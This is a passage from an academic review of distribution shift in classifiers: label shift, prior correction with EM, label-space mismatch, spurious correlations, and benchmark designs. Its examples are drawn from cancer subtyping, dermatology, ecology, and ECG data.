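Estimators of the class prior assume that both sites use the same list of classes, but breast cancer datasets do not always meet this assumption. Pathologists sort breast tumours into subtypes by gene activity, and the subtype helps to decide treatment. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a simple linear classifier on patients from METABRIC, a research dataset with six subtypes, and applied it to 987 patients from TCGA-BRCA and 266 from GSE21653. Both of these datasets use PAM50, a standard with five subtypes that leaves out METABRIC's sixth, "claudin-low".

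About 9.5% of the METABRIC training patients were claudin-low. At the target sites the share was zero by definition, so any patient the classifier put in that class counted as an error. Liu and colleagues compared two remedies: removing claudin-low from the possible answers, and running EM to correct the prior. These are the accuracies:

| | TCGA-BRCA | GSE21653 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier unchanged | 73.8% | 63.2% |
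| EM over all six classes | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low removed | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low removed, then EM | 80.7% | 74.1% |

Without added constraints, EM estimated that 7.5% of TCGA-BRCA patients and 7.2% of GSE21653 patients were claudin-low. Both figures are plausible for a slightly rarer class, and neither indicates that the class could not occur.

The reason is probably that tumours of this kind exist at both target sites under other names. In a subset of 694 TCGA-BRCA patients, the classifier labelled 64 claudin-low, and PAM50 assigned 31 of those to the basal-like subtype. EM may therefore have reasonably estimated a different quantity, the number of these patients METABRIC would have labelled claudin-low. This is another case of annotation shift, and it matters to patients because basal-like tumours are usually treated with chemotherapy.

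Once the list of classes was right, correcting the prior still helped, but more at some sites than others. Accuracy rose 5.6 points on GSE21653, where basal-like tumours are more common than in the source. On TCGA-BRCA it rose less than a point, and the average F1 score over the five subtypes fell from 0.757 to 0.737 because the correction favoured the most common subtype.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether unlabelled predictions could reveal a missing class. They tried six detection rules on 720 simulated sites. The best rule, based on EM's estimates, named exactly the right set of missing classes 55% of the time and reported a missing class at 17 of the 120 sites that had none. It was nearly perfect when nothing else had changed and much worse when the class mix and the appearance of the inputs also shifted.

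Merged classes were more dangerous than deleted ones. When the simulated site recorded one common subtype, Luminal B, as its neighbour, Luminal A, the classifier's accuracy of 79.4% looked acceptable, but the right list of classes would have raised it by 12 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should take the list from the site's documentation. When they knew the list in advance, training on five classes did about as well on TCGA-BRCA (80.0%) as correcting a six-class model, but worse on GSE21653 (69.6% against 74.1%). The evidence from real patients covers one missing class at two sites, and the simulations generated patients from normal distributions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

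### Several shifts at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tried to find out what had changed in a real shift. They trained a network to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus a class for everything else, on photographs from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They scored it by how often the right condition was among its top three predictions. The largest difference in this score between age groups was 1.05 points in the US data and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

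Their method starts with a causal diagram in which age and sex affect which condition a person has, and all three affect the photograph. For each variable, they weight the cases so that its causes match across sites, then test whether its distribution still differs. Unlike the shift-identification pipeline of Roschewitz and colleagues, which needs only unlabelled target images, this method requires labels from the target, but it can report a change in each variable separately.

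In the skin data everything had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40.
- Among people of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 classes had a significantly different frequency.
- Among people of the same age and sex with the same condition, the photographs differed.

The difference in photographs violates the assumption behind the expanded-label correction. Part of the difference may come from clinic routine. Among women over 65 with one common benign growth, the typical US case had 3 photographs and the typical Colombian case had 5, though this comparison uses only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian cases.

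The same tests on intensive care records gave equally mixed results. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients in a hospital's general units to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to the same hospital's heart units. The heart patients were older, 65% were men instead of 50%, and they had different illnesses and treatments. The reason for admission probably caused all of these differences, but it was not one of the model's inputs.

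Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions, without accounting for the shift, so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. This cut the largest accuracy gap between age groups there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the heart units the gap rose to 11.4.

These tests show that a variable changed, but not how much of the performance loss it caused. Schrouff and colleagues also warn against taking a non-significant result as proof that a variable stayed the same. Their results don't show whether the gap of 12.86 points came from older patients, a different mix of conditions or different photographs. Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes one at a time, but in a hospital's records all three change together.

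### Animals, plankton and coral reefs

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species by camera, and they can often label enough images to know the true shares. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures from 546 automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place for at least six months, and divides them into periods of about 30 days. For each camera, it reports the sum of the absolute changes in species shares from one period to the next, averaged over time. This average is V_T/T, the movement per round that governs the regret bounds for online label shift. It was 0.77 for one camera shown in the paper and 0.12 for another. On average, about 39% of the first camera's pictures and 6% of the second's would have to change species to match the next period's shares.

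The backgrounds also changed with the weather and the growth of plants. On 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues started from a model trained on a wide range of species, which was 75.8% accurate. When they trained it further on all the labelled pictures from a camera's past and tested it on the next period, accuracy fell to 53.2%. When the further training adjusted the loss for rare species and changed only a small part of the network, accuracy reached 82.2%.

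The test sets contained equal numbers of each species, so the species mix at test time did not contribute to the loss, and the study provides no evidence on whether estimating that mix would help. Old backgrounds and the shortage of pictures of rare species may have contributed. Ordinary further training on every period at once still left the model worse than no further training at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time cannot fully explain the loss.

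Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Quantification in-the-wild*, tested estimators on naturally occurring class proportions in two datasets. The first comes from an underwater instrument off Martha's Vineyard, in the United States, that photographs about 100,000 plankton and other particles a day. They trained a network on 3.3 million labelled images from 2006 to 2013, in 33 classes, and tested it on 21 randomly chosen hours from 2014 in which experts had labelled every image. The second comes from Caribbean coral reefs, with 324,732 labelled patches of sea floor in 32 classes for training and 15 stretches of reef for testing.

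They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares. On plankton, both EM and a version of the confusion-matrix correction were clearly more accurate than counting the predicted labels. EM's error was 4.7%, about what someone would get by labelling 150 random images from each hour. On the corals, both corrections were less accurate than the raw count.

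Beijbom and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of shift. They had labels for every test site, so they could compute the AUC for each common class at each site. Under label shift, a class's AUC should barely vary between sites. It varied much less on the plankton than on the corals, where the classes evidently looked different from reef to reef. EM still converged on the corals, but its estimate was wrong.

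The coral network was also less accurate, which magnifies errors, and its probabilities may have been poorly calibrated. The experiment shows that the corrections can do harm at real sites, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

The success on plankton may not carry over to other instruments. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024), which uses images from a Swiss lake, points out that one type of plankton can appear in different ways, which would violate the label shift assumption. An estimator could also be badly wrong about a rare species and still have a small total error, because a single catch-all class dominates the Martha's Vineyard images.

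Beijbom and colleagues got better results by labelling a few images at each test site. They trained the network a little further on a mixture of three-quarters old data and one-quarter newly labelled data. The error on plankton was 4.1% with 25 labels per site and 3.7% with 50, compared with 4.7% for EM. The method also worked well on the corals, so a user would not need to know in advance what kind of shift to expect.

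The drawback is that every site needs its own labels. The reef survey had taken over a million photographs, and ecologists want a separate estimate for every 30 of them, which makes about 33,000 sites. At 25 labels each, the survey would need more than 800,000 labels, which is still far fewer than the 50 million needed to label all 50 patches they use from each photograph.

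## Why the combination has been studied so little

Cheng and colleagues write that researchers have paid less attention to shifts in the mix of groups than to covariate shift or label shift. Anyone introducing a method has an interest in calling its topic neglected, so the claim needs checking. Spurious correlations and label shift each have a very large literature, but few experiments change both at once.

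### What the benchmarks and surveys cover

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image by a list of attributes, such as shape and colour, and one of these is the label. They created three kinds of shift: spurious correlation, low-data drift, in which some attribute values are rare in training, and unseen data shift, in which they are missing. They point out that the class prior depends on two things that these shifts control:

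p(y) = Σ_z p(y|z) p(z)

Suppose half of the shapes in a dataset are red and half are blue. If 90% of the red shapes and 10% of the blue ones are squares, shape and colour are correlated, but squares still make up half of the data. If 90% of the red shapes and 50% of the blue ones are squares, shape and colour are still correlated, but squares make up 70% of the data, so the class mix is uneven too. The framework can therefore represent both changes together. But Wiles and colleagues made every combination of attributes equally common in the test data, so the target's class mix never varied.

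Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They define spurious correlation, class imbalance, rare attribute values and missing attribute values as separate kinds of shift. They mark six of the datasets as having more than one kind, but group each dataset under its dominant kind to compare algorithms. The results show which algorithms help with spurious correlation and which help with class imbalance, but not which help when both are present.

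*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simultaneous shifts, but it does little to fill the gap. It tests 26 algorithms on 168 source–target pairs, combining the same three shifts as Wiles and colleagues two or three at a time, and it also assumes a uniform test distribution. Only three of the pairs come from field data that was not resampled. One of these uses wildlife photographs in which some species are much more common than others, but the camera locations also change, and the results do not separate the two effects.

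Surveys divide the subject in the same way. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) names selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift as the three main causes of distribution shift and gives each its own section. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for dealing with spurious correlations and discusses four related research areas, but label shift is not one of them. The survey gives the expanded-label method one sentence, under "Specialized Methods", next to a method for reinforcement learning.

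| Work | Class prior | Spurious correlation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues (19 methods) | Uniform at the target | Varied | No |
| Yang and colleagues (20 algorithms) | Uneven in some training sets | Present in some training sets | In some datasets, but not analysed as a combination |
| Jeon, Choi and colleagues (26 algorithms) | Uniform at the target, except perhaps in field data | Varied, alone and with two other shifts | No |
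| Liu, Tang and colleagues (survey) | Own section | Own section | Separate causes |
| Jiang and colleagues (survey) | Not a related area | Whole subject | One sentence |

RLSbench has the opposite gap, since it varies the class prior but not the correlation with spurious attributes. One would expect to find the combination in these five works, though they are not a systematic review. Newer work still uses the old design. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the usual practice as training on data with a strong correlation and testing on data that is balanced or breaks the correlation.

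Jeon, Choi and colleagues found that adding their other two shifts to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further. They never changed the target's prior, so their result does not show that a changed prior would matter as little. A changed prior and a changed correlation can make each other worse, as in the earlier worked example, where the changed correlation distorted the prevalence estimate more when the disease was rarer.

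### A causal model with a fixed prior

Part of the explanation is the causal diagram that researchers usually draw. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, find the same assumption in several earlier papers. Something in the background links the disease y to the attribute z, and both affect the input x. The target can then differ from the source only in how the attribute is distributed within each class:

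p_t(x, y, z) = p_s(x|y, z) p_s(y) p_t(z|y)

In this diagram, p_s(y) is the same at both sites, so anyone who starts from it has no new prior to estimate. That assumption suits an experiment in which researchers paste images of birds onto different backgrounds. Blaas and colleagues call it potentially unrealistic in healthcare, because heart disease, for example, should be more common in an older population.

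### Scores and data that leave the prior out

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), like much other work on spurious correlations, aims for high worst-group accuracy. This score also hides the effect of the prior, because researchers compute accuracy separately within each group, so group sizes don't affect it. The classifier in the earlier worked example has a worst-group accuracy of 60% at any hospital. But the share of its alarms that are real falls from 73% at the source to 46% at the target, and would be only about 3% if the target's prevalence fell to 1%.

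This score makes sense when the target's group mix is unknown, which is the case Yang and colleagues consider. They look for the classifier with the lowest loss on the worst possible mix. The average loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst mix therefore consists entirely of the worst group, and minimising the worst-group loss protects against every mix, including every class prior. The guarantee is only a minimum, however, and 60% accuracy is poor at a hospital where almost everyone is healthy.

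Researchers on spurious correlations also tend to assume that they have no data from the target. Jeon, Choi and colleagues chose algorithms that need no information about the target because they considered this the more general problem. EM and the confusion-matrix equations both require target inputs, so neither can be used in this setting. Wiles and colleagues note that reweighting the training data requires the true distribution of the attributes, and that researchers often use a uniform distribution instead to avoid bias and improve fairness. A uniform distribution is a poor guess at the target prior for a disease that affects 1% of patients.

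Studying the combination requires both target inputs and attribute labels. Label-shift studies usually have the inputs but not the attribute labels, which are scarce. Yang and colleagues used 12 datasets, two of which have no recorded attributes. They call the setting in which attributes are unknown in both training and validation data the hardest and most realistic. In that setting, methods that work on groups can use only classes. The expanded-label method then becomes an ordinary label-shift correction and makes the error it was designed to prevent.

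Rare groups make it even harder to build a test. In the version of the CheXpert chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images. A target of 10,000 images in which that group made up a quarter would need 2,500 images from it. The CelebA photographs have 40 labelled attributes, but Jeon, Choi and colleagues used only four, one of them as the class, because there were too few images for the others.

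### When the attribute causes the disease

The assumption of a fixed prior fails most clearly when the attribute is a cause of the disease. Blaas and colleagues use the example of body mass index (BMI) and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A high BMI can lead to the disease, and both affect an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If people with a high BMI become more common, the target distribution is

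p_t(x, y, z) = p_s(x|y, z) p_s(y|z) p_t(z)

Suppose 20% of people with a high BMI have the disease and 5% of other people do. At a hospital where 30% of patients have a high BMI, prevalence is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. At a hospital where 60% do, it is 14%. The share of diseased patients who have a high BMI also rises, from 63% to 86%, so the ECGs of diseased patients look different on average. The difference in BMI therefore changes both the class prior and p(x|y), which violates the label-shift assumption.

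This case has an easy solution if the hospital records BMI. Blaas and colleagues prove that p(y|x, z) is the same at both sites, so a classifier that uses both the ECG and BMI needs no correction. Correcting it for the rise in prevalence from 9.5% to 14% would do harm, even with an exact estimate of the new prevalence. The correction would multiply everyone's odds of disease by 1.55, so a patient whose true probability is 50% would get 61%. The hospital can also work out the new prevalence without any ECGs, by counting its patients with a high BMI and using the source's two disease rates.

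A classifier that ignores BMI does worse. For an ECG that fits all four groups equally well, the right probability is 20% for a patient with a high BMI and 5% for anyone else. This classifier gives both patients 9.5%, which is too low even as an average at the second hospital.

Blaas and colleagues confirmed in simulations that leaving out the attribute can make a model perform worse. In one, a higher signal indicated disease in patients without the attribute and health in patients with it. A model that used only the signal did worse than random guessing once more than 80% of patients had the attribute, compared with 40% at the source. A model that also used the attribute stayed close to the best possible result throughout. In another simulation, the attribute added little information, and including it made almost no difference.

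When Blaas and colleagues simulated the usual diagram, with a fixed prior and a changing correlation, neither model was reliable, and using the attribute could make results worse. A developer therefore needs to know which diagram applies. They suggest either checking whether p(y|z) is the same at both sites, which requires some records of the disease and the attribute from the target site, or relying on medical knowledge.

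Their test on real ECGs showed a much smaller benefit. They used a public set of 21,837 recordings with age as the attribute, and raised the share of patients over 74 from 25% to 90%. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of heart problem, with or without age as an input. Adding age helped slightly for heart attacks and for faults in the heart's electrical conduction, but not consistently across all four. Resampling patients by age from a single dataset keeps the disease rate within each age group about the same, so the experiment is no evidence that these rates stay the same between real hospitals.

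### What average scores hide

Researchers may also have had little reason to look for the combination, because benchmarks seemed to show that spurious correlations were uncommon in practice. In comparisons of many models, those with higher accuracy on source data are usually more accurate on new data too. If the models that do best on source data relied on correlations that fail at the target, they would probably do worse there than other models.

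Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging produces much of this pattern. In one experiment, they took 1,800 models trained on four datasets to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the target images that made this correlation as low as possible, and checked the result on models not used in the search. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the target, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on source data tended to do worse there.

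A hospital whose patients resembled that subset would probably pick a poor model if it chose the one with the highest source accuracy. It could not detect the problem by checking the class prior, because normal X-rays made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole target. The subset differed from the whole target in sex, race and the share of patients with support devices.

The evidence that spurious correlations cause the reversal is indirect. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets of images that show the reversal, and they infer its cause from what those images have in common. Two checks support their explanation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just hard cases. But most datasets have no records that would show what the images share. The size of the effect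 also varies. On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had 250 images, or 6% of the target.

### The case for ignoring the prior

One could argue that the combination needs no separate study, because training on balanced groups deals with both problems. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who kept the features a network had learned in ordinary training and retrained only its final classifier on balanced samples. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets where spurious correlation was the main shift and by 11.9 points where class imbalance was. The retraining did nothing for rare or missing attribute values.

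The argument holds when worst-group accuracy is the goal, or when the class mix at the target site is unknown and nobody can collect data there. It also holds when nearly every input is unambiguous, because the class prior then hardly affects the prediction.

It fails when someone needs a probability or has to act on an alarm. If the 90/90 test is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, it gives a flagged patient a 90% probability of disease, when the correct figure at 1% prevalence is 8.3%. Yang and colleagues saw this problem in their results. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning more of the predictions for that class were wrong. They warn against using worst-group accuracy alone for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

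Group balancing is also not always reliable by itself. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by LaBonte and others in which two common ways of balancing groups could lower worst-group accuracy late in training. Jeon, Choi and colleagues found that, without pre-training, Group DRO averaged 48.2% accuracy on their three field datasets, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training. With pre-training, Group DRO averaged 64.4% and ordinary training 61.6%.

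Balancing and correcting for the prior are also compatible, since the expanded-label correction can start from a classifier trained on balanced groups.

### Recent exceptions

Several researchers have now studied both changes together. Sun and colleagues used the expanded label in 2022, Chen and colleagues used SEES, and the medical pipeline for identifying mixed shifts also covers both changes. But in March 2025, *A generalized approach to label shift* still described SEES as the only known method developed for sparse joint shift.

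That paper studies the case where p(y|z) changes, whether or not the overall prior does. In its example, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have a disease at the source, compared with 50% and 10% at the target, perhaps because prevention for older people is poor there. If the two age groups are equally large, prevalence is 30% at both sites. A label-shift correction with the true prevalence would therefore change nothing, although the odds of disease should rise by half for older patients and fall by more than half for younger ones. A patient with a 50% probability of disease at the source should get 60% at the target if older and 31% if younger.

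The method, CPSM, estimates these changes with a version of EM. It starts from a regression that predicts the class from z, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each patient's source probabilities by q(y|z)/p(y|z), where q(y|z) is the current estimate for the target, and rescale them to sum to one.
2. Refit the regression, using the corrected probabilities as fractional labels.

Unlike the expanded-label method, it does not need to estimate how common each value of z is. On artificial data and hospital records from the MIMIC database, it had higher balanced accuracy than methods built for label shift or sparse joint shift. The gain over label-shift methods was largest when p(y|z) changed and the prior did not.

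Cheng and colleagues argue that label shift poorly describes medical records that include age or sex, because a disease does not cause either. Covariate shift is also a poor description, because symptoms do not cause the disease. They therefore make an assumption of the same form as sparse joint shift, in which demographic features may change along with the disease. Their method improved accuracy at the target in simulations and on a semi-synthetic version of Waterbirds.
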